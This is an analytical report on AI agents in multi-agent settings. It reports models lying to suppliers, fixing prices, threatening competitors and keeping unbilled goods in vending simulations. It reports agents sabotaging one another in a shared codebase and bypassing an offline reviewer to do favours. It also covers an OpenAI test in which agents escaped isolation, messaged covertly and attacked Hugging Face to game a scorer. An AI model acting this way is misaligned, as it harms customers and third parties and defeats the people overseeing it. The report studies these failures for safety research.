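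Mythos Preview, a more capable model, went further. Playing against Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, it made a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies, then threatened to cut them off unless it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that the supplier hadn't billed it for. But Anthropic notes that Andon Labs tested only an earlier version, and expects the final one would have behaved at least modestly better. According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.7 was part of the same series of deceptive and power-seeking models.

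These models were ruthless, whereas the simplest form of the distribution-shift account predicts that they would be too trusting. Their treatment of the customer with the refund is especially hard for this account to explain. Single-agent fine-tuning is full of people who sincerely want help, so a model should have had plenty of practice at treating them fairly.

Obedience to the stated objective is a better explanation. Anthropic says the solo prompt was unusually direct in inviting single-minded optimisation, but is not certain how much the wording contributed. It warns developers to be more careful with such prompts for Opus 4.6 than for earlier models, which implies that the prompt is only part of the explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, refused to collude in the same business, saying that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. The later models were apparently more willing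 to treat an instruction to make money as permission to lie.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that training Opus 4.7 with a focus on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8, which did not show the same misconduct in the vending business. Opus 4.8 also earned less, which Anthropic attributes to its being easier to scam and worse at negotiating with other agents.

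| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7, final balance | Opus 4.8, final balance |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, a supplier talked it into paying over $9,000 for a "membership". That payment could account for much of the difference, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. Opus 4.8 also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 obtained, which can greatly reduce profit. For example, a seller that charges $2.50 for a drink makes $1.75 if the drink cost $0.75, but only $1.00 if it cost $1.50.

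The distribution-shift account predicts both results. Removing adversaries from training made the model worse at dealing with them. But practice against agents that cheat also seems to have helped produce a model that cheats, a side effect the account doesn't cover.

One possible reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, and undetected lies often earn it in a simulated market. In later experiments with social dilemmas, language models learned greedy play this way. Another possible reason is that a model trained among swindlers learns to distrust everyone, much as the "antisocial" copy in Kumar and colleagues' trust game sent little money even to generous partners. In its short account of the decision, Anthropic does not say which of these happened or how large the effect was.

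The losses to scammers also do not show which kind of miscalibration Opus 4.8 had. It may have thought the wholesalers were honest, or it may have known that many were not and paid them anyway. To find out, someone would have to stop the simulation before a payment and ask the model how likely the supplier was to deliver.

Andon Labs found none of the earlier models' deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8, but it still fixed prices, though less often. In one run, it considered whether a competitor might report it for collusion, decided that the rules did not clearly forbid coordination, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. Unlike Sonnet 4.5, it usually cited the risk of punishment when it refused to collude. If that was why it refused, it might have colluded more in a market where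 it expected no penalty.

### Other differences between the two versions

Anthropic removed two kinds of training together, and they may have had different effects. The business training could have taught Opus 4.7 to lie for profit while the adversarial training taught it to spot scams. In that case, Anthropic could have dropped only the business training. Or the adversarial training may have caused the lying. Separating their effects would require training four copies of one model, one with neither kind of training, one with each kind alone, and one with both, then measuring how much money each copy lost to dishonest suppliers and how many lies it told to honest ones.

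Opus 4.8 also differed from Opus 4.7 in many other ways. Anthropic reports better honesty on a range of tests unrelated to vending machines, including a tenfold reduction on a measure of overconfidence. Whatever produced those improvements may also have made the model more honest in business. But Opus 4.8 did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, which Andon Labs lists as a robotics test, and a lack of training with adversarial agents is unlikely to explain that.

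A general loss of ability cannot explain the poor business results, because Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on nearly all of Anthropic's capability tests. In one test, where agents complete business workflows across dozens of applications with no opponent, Opus 4.8 passed 15.5% of tasks, compared with 9.9% for Opus 4.7.

Opus 4.8 was also more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection when operating a computer. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. When Anthropic tested the models with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, single attempts succeeded 7.14% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.46% of the time against Opus 4.7. Given 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in seven of 14 test cases against Opus 4.8 and one of 14 against Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not connect this to the training it removed,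 and Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 in web browsing, although the attackers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7. Still, a model that had lost some general wariness would fail in both the market and the computer tests.

Memory limits are a more mundane explanation for part of the gap. When a run exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once, the system summarizes the earlier material, and details are lost. With both models at Max effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so its history was summarized more than twice as many times. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes. After so many summaries and rewrites, it could easily lose track of which wholesaler had cheated it.

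Opus 4.8 at High effort reasoned about as much as Opus 4.7 did at Max, so comparing those settings is fairer. This reduces the gap in final balance from $7,945 to $5,150, so excessive reasoning might account for about a third of the original gap. Even this may overstate the role of memory, because Petersson found no clear link between models' breakdowns and when their memory filled up, though in much weaker models. The thirtyfold figure for scams seems to come from the Max runs, which Andon Labs did first, so it may partly reflect forgetting.

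Opus 4.8 often identified its environment as a simulation. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 could distinguish real transcripts from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. A model may behave better when it suspects a test. In the vending business, though, Opus 4.8 sometimes cited penalties that the designers might have programmed as a reason to behave well, and sometimes reasoned that collusion in a simulation hurt nobody. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in other evaluations, the model's behaviour changed only modestly, which suggests that awareness is not the main reason for the improvement.

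None of these confounds explains why the model got worse at exactly the things Anthropic had stopped teaching, so there is fairly good evidence that adversarial training protected Opus 4.7 from exploitation. The evidence that this training also made Opus 4.7 dishonest is weaker, because business training is at least as likely a cause and Opus 4.6 had already behaved in much the same way.

### Later models

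In May 2026, Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve a model's business skills while keeping it honest. The models that followed differ from one another in too many ways to show whether such training works, but Opus 4.8's better conduct did not persist in them.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, released in June, as a partial step back towards the earlier models. The model lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from another distributor, and it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to initiate price-fixing. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would show a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent other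 agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, but the difference in volume doesn't fully account for its attempts at coordination, which made up more than twice as large a share of its emails.

In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then considered proposing it under the name of market stabilisation. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to induce it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids behaviour that is easy to detect more than behaviour that is harmful.

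Despite this misconduct, Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort and finished behind both of its opponents in the Arena. The memory explanation also fits Fable 5 less well, because its balances were similar at every effort level. In a correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic gives High, not Max, as the model's best setting.

In July, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. It recognised that price-fixing might violate American antitrust law but moved towards it anyway. It also broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, which is consistent with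 these results because inventing quotes and fixing prices were not new behaviours.

Breaking truces makes sense under the Arena's instructions. A cartel that includes every seller raises all their profits together, so it doesn't help a model that has been told to do better than the rest. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol broke a price agreement. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50, and Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. It then charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. If all three sellers keep to such an agreement, each sells one of every three bottles and makes $0.65, while a seller that undercuts the others by a cent sells all three and makes $1.92. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified.

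By September, the newest models had stopped colluding openly, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three still deceived their suppliers.

| Model | Average solo balance | Price-fixing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 (Max) or $5,787 (High) | Yes, but less often | None found |
| Fable 5 | Less than Opus 4.7 | Initiated it | Invented a rival quote |
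| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed it, joined it and broke truces | Invented rival quotes |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | None | Invented price histories and misstated agreed terms |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | None | Hid duplicate shipments as a written policy |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | None | Kept goods it had not paid for |

Opus 4.8 is the only model in the table with no known deception, and it also had the least money. This was partly because of an empty machine, overpriced drinks and payments to swindlers. An honest model could avoid all three, so the result doesn't show that honesty costs money.

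The most recent result makes the whole test harder to interpret, because how a model treats suppliers it thinks are fictional is weak evidence of how it would treat real ones. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 finished twelfth. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it suspected all year that it was in a test and recalled details from a paper about the benchmark, such as that each product has a reference price and a base level of sales. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. It was partly right, since the designers had planned for both. But distrusting everyone did not make up for its weak commercial skills. It bargained poorly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

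### Resisting exploitation without lying

GPT-5.5 offers some evidence that a model can do well among rivals without joining their schemes. It finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in the May Arena games and ahead of Fable 5 in the June games, where it never accepted an invitation to fix prices. It is only a partial counterexample, because refusing to join cartels does not prove that it was always truthful with suppliers. Later OpenAI models are no clearer examples. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price agreement and then broke it, and GPT-6 Sol did not collude but kept goods it had not paid for.

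A simpler reason to think that an agent can resist fraud without deceiving others is that most defences against fraud involve no deception. The purchasing agent in the earlier example protected itself by paying to check suppliers' claims, and an agent in the vending business can refuse to pay in advance or start with a small order. Much hard bargaining doesn't require deception either. Opus 5 and Fable 5 invented lower quotes to put pressure on suppliers, but a real lower quote from another supplier gives the same leverage and takes only one more email. Where a supplier really is the cheapest, an agent can still gain by inventing a lower quote, so an honest agent would have to forgo some profit.

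If so, the problem with Opus 4.7's training may have been the reward rather than the adversaries. A score based on the final balance rewards money saved by withholding a refund as much as money saved by checking carefully. Training that kept the swindlers but penalised the model's own lies might have made it wary without making it dishonest. The training would have to detect those lies reliably, or the model might learn to prefer lies that are hard to detect, as Andon Labs suspects happened with Fable 5.

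### Collusion without a private channel

Price-fixing needs separate treatment because it can arise among sellers that never deceive one another. Models in the Arena arranged their cartels by email, but Anthropic's own pricing game suggests that blocking or reading such messages would not be enough to prevent collusion. In that game, groups of three to eight agents, each seeking profit, colluded even without a private channel.

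Economic theory explains how this is possible. Suppose n sellers with the same costs all charge a high price and share the customers equally, so that each makes 1/n of the total profit m every day. A seller that undercuts slightly takes almost all of m for one day. If the others respond by cutting their prices to cost, it makes nothing from then on. Let δ be the value that a seller puts on a dollar of profit tomorrow compared with a dollar today. Keeping the price high is worth more when

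$$\frac{m}{n(1-\delta)} \ge m, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

Three sellers can sustain the high price only if δ, the weight each puts on tomorrow's profit relative to today's, is at least 0.67. For eight sellers, it must be at least 0.875. An agent that cares about its balance at the end of a long period values tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so even eight sellers can meet that threshold. They can keep the price high without exchanging messages if they see one another's prices and expect a cut to bring retaliation.

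Opus 5 responded to Sol's one-cent price cut by matching it, which cost Sol almost nothing compared with what it had gained overnight. Opus 4.8's threat of a full price war was a much stronger deterrent, and is the kind of response the theory assumes. A known final day weakens a cartel because nobody can punish a cut made on the last day, and sellers who foresee this have a reason to cut earlier.

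Training with adversarial agents would probably do little to prevent this sort of collusion. It could even make it easier, since sellers that predict one another's reactions well can keep prices high without discussing it. The sellers are cooperating successfully, but their customers pay more, and an agent whose objective counts only the seller's profit has no reason to care about that.

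## Claude agents facing a liar, a lone dissenter and a rival

A bad result in the vending business could come from misplaced trust, poor bargaining or a cluttered memory. Anthropic's August 2026 experiments are simpler, and three of them focus on how an agent judges other agents. The strongest model tested was Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted partners.

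### Four scouts, one of them lying

In the first experiment, a listener agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a situation it cannot see. It relies on four scripted scouts, which report on overlapping parts of the situation. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. Nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

Suppose the bridge route takes 20 minutes and the tunnel takes 30. Two honest scouts report 20 minutes for the bridge and the liar reports 60. A listener that averages the reports expects the bridge to take 33 minutes, so it takes the tunnel and loses 10 minutes. But if only one scout lies and the others make no mistakes, two scouts who agree must be right, so the listener can identify the liar from this one disagreement.

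Anthropic compared the models with two fixed policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports throughout, while "learn who lies" drops a scout once it has contradicted two others. How quickly the second policy works depends on the liar. If the liar lies with probability ℓ in each round, and a share c of its lies concern something that two other scouts also report, the chance that it is still unexposed after k rounds is

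$$(1 - \ell c)^k$$

With ℓ and c both at 0.5, a lying scout has a 24% chance of going undetected for five rounds and a 6% chance for ten. A scout that lies only a tenth of the time has a 60% chance of going undetected for ten rounds, but it does less damage. Even an agent following the better policy therefore makes some mistakes before it finds the liar.

As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 0.85, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models, which are smaller, fell to 0.62. Over 15 decisions, that is about two mistakes for Mythos 5 and nearly six for the Sonnet models. Newer models generally came closer to the better policy, and the models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios.

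A scripted scout is easy to catch lying because it doesn't change its behaviour when the listener becomes suspicious. The experiment tests ordinary co-player shift but not adversarial selection. A liar who told the truth until the one decision that mattered would leave no contradictions to find. The scores also record only the listener's choices, so they cannot show whether the Sonnet models missed the contradictions or noticed them and kept averaging anyway.

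### Believing the only one who knows

The second experiment uses a *hidden profile*, a type of task that the social psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. In this task, the facts that everyone in the group knows favour the worse option, and the facts that only individual members know favour the better one.

For example, four agents have to buy one of two houses for a client. All four know that the house on Oak Street is larger, cheaper and closer to the station than the one on Elm Street, advantages worth $30,000 to the client. Only one agent has read the survey, which found that the Oak Street foundations need $80,000 of repairs. This makes Elm Street the better choice by $50,000, but the group will choose it only if that agent mentions the survey and enough of the others believe it.

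Simple arithmetic works against the private fact. If each agent that knows a fact has a probability q of mentioning it, a fact known to n agents comes up with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

When q is 30%, a fact that all four agents know comes up 76% of the time and the survey only 30%.

Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss such choices, including hiring and investment decisions, and then vote. Each model's groups did this 400 times, and a majority required three of the four votes. Mythos 5 groups gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time, while the other models' groups did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. If the four agents had voted by tossing coins, the better option would have won a majority 31% of the time, so most models did about as badly as chance or worse.

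People make the same mistake. *Consilience* describes a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups talked much more about facts everyone knew than about private ones, and chose correctly less often than groups whose members had all the facts. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) adds that people tend to share the facts that support the option they already prefer. Conflicting interests are not the main cause, since most groups in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* chose the worse option even though all participants had the same preferences and were paid for good decisions.

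A direct comparison of people and models comes from Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In their tasks, no single agent can find the answer alone. In one, a village has to choose an evacuation route. One leader knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact rules out the bridge without the other. Groups of four people and groups of four GPT-4.1 agents tried three such tasks:

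| | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion | Correct with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at using a full set of facts but worse at getting them through discussion. Discussion closed just over half of the gap for people and less than a third for GPT-4.1. However, the models were instructed to keep each message to one or two sentences, which may have made them less likely to list the facts they had.

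When Li and colleagues forced every agent to disclose all its facts in its first message, accuracy reached 93% for GPT-4.1 and 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a set of 18 tasks. The agents could use the private facts once they heard them, so their main problem was failing to share them. Anthropic presents its version partly as a test of whether a group will trust a lone dissenter, but the low scores may also come from dissenters who never spoke up. Counting how often the decisive fact appeared in the discussion would help distinguish distrust from failure to share.

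### Why no single level of trust works

Suppose the agent with the survey does speak up, and the other three think its claim has probability t of being true. Oak Street's expected advantage, in thousands of dollars, is then 30 − 80t, so they should switch to Elm Street if t is above 37.5%. But a dishonest agent working for the owner of the Elm Street house could make the same claim about the foundations.

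| How the group treats a lone claim | The claim is true | The claim is a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Always 25% likely to be true | Buys Oak Street and loses $50,000 | Buys Oak Street, correctly |
| Always 50% likely to be true | Buys Elm Street, correctly | Buys Elm Street and loses $30,000 |
| Depends on the source | Can choose correctly | Can choose correctly |

More suspicion helps the listener with the lying scout but hurts the group with the honest surveyor. Anthropic also says that a single adjustment to fix one problem would make the other worse.

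The group needs to know whether the others were in a position to check. The honest scouts had seen the same bridge as the liar, so their disagreement was evidence against its report. The three agents that had not read the survey knew nothing about the foundations, so their silence was no evidence that the foundations were sound. A good listener also keeps track of who has been right before and asks to see the survey. Courts similarly give less weight to witnesses who stand to gain, but they do not dismiss a witness merely for being alone.

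Li and colleagues tested a blunt remedy on three tasks and found a similar problem with it. They told one agent in each group of four to argue against the others, which raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

### Three agents and one codebase

In the third experiment, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to translate the same program, one into Rust, one into Go and one into TypeScript. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. They worked for four hours on a shared system, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model.

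All the models soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, hid what they were doing and tried to shut one another out. Some runs ended when one copy won by force, others when all but one gave up, and others in a truce. In many truces, the copies undid their sabotage, apologised in writing and asked for a human to step in. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled.

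The agents had little reason to suspect malice. Either a saboteur or a colleague with different instructions would replace an agent's work, so an agent that finds its work replaced has learned little about which one it faces. If one in twenty such conflicts involves a saboteur, the agent should still consider sabotage about 5% likely. Retaliating wouldn't help it tell the two apart, because a colleague under attack would fight back too, and that response would look like proof of hostility. The agent would learn far more by asking the other agent what it is trying to do.

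Some agents did consider that the others might be innocent. One Mythos Preview agent noted that locking the others out could harm "real colleagues", then weighed this against the harm of an endless conflict. The agents in these runs gave the others too little benefit of the doubt, which is the opposite of the listener's error.

The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more restrained than it was. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. All three agents were also copies of one model, and Anthropic found that copies think alike. In a different experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their project the same name. A proposal that seems fair to one copy will probably seem fair to the others, so a truce might be harder to reach among three different models.

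A truce also may not be good for the users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to write all three versions and keep the fastest. In one, the Rust agent proposed the contest because it expected to win, and reminded itself not to look as if it was choosing a convenient measure. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded politely and abandoned what their users had asked for. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues that the decision should have gone back to a human, since no agreement among the agents could satisfy all three users. It also notes that Anthropic created the conflict deliberately, so the results show how such a conflict unfolds but not how often one occurs.

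### How much lack of exposure explains

Anthropic says models misplaced their trust because they have had limited exposure to exploiters and are not disposed to use what they know about sources. It attributes the conflict over the codebase to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failing to consider the other agents' goals.

Lack of exposure to exploitative agents fits the scout experiment well, but not the codebase experiment, where a model that had met few hostile agents should have been slow to suspect hostility. A broader version of the distribution-shift account fits better, in which the models have had too little practice with independent agents of any kind, including innocent ones with incompatible goals. In solo programming tasks, anything that keeps the model from finishing the program is usually a fault to remove, and the agents treated one another much as they would treat such faults.

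The failures on hidden-profile tasks are harder to explain by lack of exposure to other agents, because people spend their whole lives among others with their own knowledge and interests and still fail at these tasks. Models may have learned to fail this way from human writing, or any group may find the tasks hard because private facts have fewer chances to come up.

The claim about disposition has more support. If agents have the knowledge but don't use it, prompting should help without further training. Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents that others might hold different information, which raised accuracy on the three tasks from 23% to 37%. An instruction to share everything raised it to 47%, well below the 73% that agents reached when they had all the facts.

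A set procedure seemed to work better. In two opening rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. On the 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 4% to 80%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17% to 73%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had reached 55% on the full set of 65 tasks, so the starting figures are suspiciously low and the improvement is probably exaggerated. Even so, the agents evidently had most of the ability they needed. Similarly, in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, Grok made good use of its trust ratings only after receiving advice on how to use them.

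### The case for capability

Mythos 5, the most capable model, did best in all three experiments, which favours the capability explanation over the distribution-shift account.

General reasoning ability is not enough to make groups perform well, though. Li and colleagues tested 15 models from four families and found that groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for one agent with all the facts. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. Several versions of GPT-5 did no better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, while Gemini 2.5 Pro groups reached 67%. Anthropic says that performance on its hidden profiles rises with intelligence, but the jump from at most 36% to about 85% could equally reflect something new in Mythos 5's training.

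If capability is the cause, the relevant skill is probably working out what other agents know and want. That skill does not make a model benign. Mythos 5, under the name Fable 5, started price-fixing in the vending business, and sellers in Anthropic's pricing game also had to predict one another to collude. Mythos 5 is also not generally more careful than its predecessors. According to Anthropic's system card, it took destructive actions more often than Opus 4.8 in programming tests designed to provoke them, though both did so rarely.

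Newer models may also avoid conflict without getting better at resolving it. When Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game, the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 groups each proposed hundreds of changes and abandoned most because the changes clashed. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview groups completed most of their changes, mainly because agents kept to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still finished their work.

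### Missing comparisons

Anthropic tested no base models. A base Claude model might not manage a four-hour programming task, but Anthropic could show it the scouts' reports and measure how much weight it gave each one. If it discounted the liar more than the fine-tuned version did, fine-tuning would be a likely cause of the gullibility. There are also no human scores for the scouts or the shared codebase, and the human results on hidden profiles come from different tasks. Without human scores on the same tasks, it is unclear whether 0.85 is poor or better than most people would manage.

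The differences in training are mostly unknown. According to Anthropic's system card, fine-tuning aimed to make Mythos 5 an assistant with the values in the company's published constitution. The card's general description of the training does not mention other agents. If Mythos 5 was trained more among other agents than earlier models were, its results would support the distribution-shift explanation as much as the capability explanation.

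One publicly known difference between the models is that Opus 4.8 lacked the adversarial training that Anthropic had given Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 still settled most of its codebase conflicts within two hours, so a model can learn to settle conflicts without that training. Anthropic's account of the experiments does not mention Opus 4.7. If exposure to exploiters matters, Opus 4.7 should be better than Opus 4.8 at spotting the lying scout, despite being older and generally weaker. If that exposure made it more suspicious in general, Opus 4.7 should also do worse on the hidden profiles and take longer to settle codebase conflicts.

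## Agents that help and follow other agents against their instructions

In Anthropic's shared codebase, agents mistook other agents with incompatible tasks for saboteurs. When tasks do not conflict, models can instead help another agent so readily that they bypass the procedures meant to oversee them both. Fine-tuning rewards a model for doing what users ask, and the model may also learn to do what other agents ask, even though they are not users and have no authority over it.

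### Favours while the reviewer is away

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested this with FavorBench, a set of small programming projects shared by two copies of one model. Each copy can edit only the files it owns. One copy, the requester, keeps getting tasks that need a change to a file the other copy owns. It is instructed to ask a reviewer, which approves only changes that do no harm. After two practice tasks, the reviewer goes offline for the remaining ten. The owner could make the change, but it earns points only for its own task and can't expect a favour in return, because the two never swap roles during a run.

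Across four models, owners did at least one favour in 58.8% of runs. In a second benchmark, adapted from real open-source projects, they did so in 95%. About half of the FavorBench favours were volunteered, meaning that the owner carried out a request addressed only to the reviewer. Owners explicitly refused in 1.4% of tasks. When they didn't help, they usually did nothing or endorsed the change without making it.

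Some favours harm a third team that is not there to object. Suppose the requester needs a longer time limit, and the owner changes the default in a shared settings file. The requester's program now works, but another team's service relied on the old value. A separate setting would have suited both. In tasks with traps of this kind, 43.7% of favours harmed the absent team, although a safe alternative always existed.

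Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always found the safe alternative, and at most 1.4% of its favours on these tasks did harm. For the other three models, 50% to 75% of favours did harm, or 25% to 52% when the practice tasks had also contained traps. Claude did the fewest favours in FavorBench, on 29% of tasks, but the most in the realistic projects, on 89%. So a model can be very willing to help another agent and still avoid harming others.

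Choudhury and colleagues then tried changing the rules, using only GPT-6-Luna:

| Change | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours on trap tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 45% |
| Send requests only to the reviewer | 61% | 44% |
| No shared channel | 20% | 33% |
| Do only your own task | 0% | No favours |

Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer stopped requesters from asking owners directly, but owners kept acting on the requests they saw. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required ended the favours, but requesters then had no way to finish their tasks. Owners had apparently been using a gap in their instructions, since they complied once a rule applied to them.

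They also put their own work first. When the researchers cut the owner's turns per task from 15 to eight, the favour rate halved to 43%, and with four turns it fell to zero. Four turns were still enough to help, since an explicit instruction to do so brought the rate back to 87%.

Two other measures made favours safer without banning them. One was a penalty for harm, and the other was automatic reports that traced each broken service to the edit responsible. In runs made up entirely of traps, owners did favours on 77.5% of tasks, and 43.9% of those favours did harm. The penalty reduced these figures to 70.5% and 24.1%. The reports reduced the harmful share to 20.7% but raised the favour rate to 87%. Harmful favours fell from 34% of tasks to 17% with the penalty and 18% with the reports, and more requesters finished with the reports than with the penalty.

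These results are consistent with helpfulness towards users extending to other agents. But human programmers also do favours for colleagues when a reviewer is away, and models could have learned this from human writing. A more direct test would keep the request the same and vary whether it comes from a user, another agent or an automatic log. If fine-tuning has made a model helpful to anyone who asks, the source should make little difference.

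### Secrets under social pressure

Agents may also give one another information they should keep private. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) tested this on a simulated social network where thousands of agents interacted over a simulated month under varying social pressure. Agents violated privacy more in longer exchanges than in single messages.

Continued pressure may have made the agents less cautious, but they also have more chances to slip in a longer exchange. A model that gives something away in 2% of its replies, whatever the pressure, would do so at least once in 18% of ten-reply exchanges.

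### The attack on Hugging Face

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tests OpenAI was running in July 2026 to see how well its models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but many of them found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained passwords and other credentials, as well as a limited amount of private data. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

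OpenAI let three researchers from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

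Most of these agents were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents wanted to trick the automatic scorer and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. They could already get the right answers by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

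Anderson reports that OpenAI believes subagent training, which teaches agents to work under an orchestrating agent, played an important role in making them defer to other agents. In its narrower published explanation, OpenAI traces the unauthorised communication to training its models to delegate work and share information through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channels, and the training reinforced the habit.

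OpenAI says that agents "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents", but does not attribute this to subagent training. In one case, an agent paused because its task did not cover an attack on a real company. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

Subagent training could plausibly produce this mistake. A subagent's instructions normally come from an agent working on the same job, so following them is correct. On the message board, similar instructions came from agents that had other tasks and no authority to give them. OpenAI's technical report also describes the board as outside the situations the models had trained in.

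This incident is an example of co-player shift, but it followed from multi-agent training. The models had practised with other agents but apparently hadn't practised refusing them enough. The incident therefore supports the criticism that training includes too few bad actors, and suggests that adding other agents to training is not enough.

### Deference or a shared interest

Some agents put the group first by running experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, so that others could learn about the scorer. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers who had little time left and pressured those who hesitated. But several volunteers reasoned that they had already lost their chance of passing, so they had little to lose by helping. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments dropped its own attempt when it judged the risk to its task too high.

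Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. By its labels, 97 agents cited an interest in the scorer, 25 cited an assignment from another agent, and 21 cited a wish to help peers or the group. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers did not check the labels in detail. Still, the figures suggest that most agents joined because they expected to benefit, and that deference was a secondary cause. Agents that want the same thing can work together without much deference. Some agents refused to take part, calling the attack unethical.

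The research model's training differed in other ways that could explain its behaviour. According to OpenAI's report, quoted by CyberScoop, the model "was trained to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration". Persistence may have mattered as much as collaboration, since agents that worked longer were more likely to end up on the board. The model had also trained while an earlier unauthorised board was running, so it may have learned this behaviour directly. During one of its training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

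The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' reasoning, and it had reduced the models' refusals to measure their full hacking ability. In later tests with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. As in FavorBench, the models' conduct depended heavily on their instructions.

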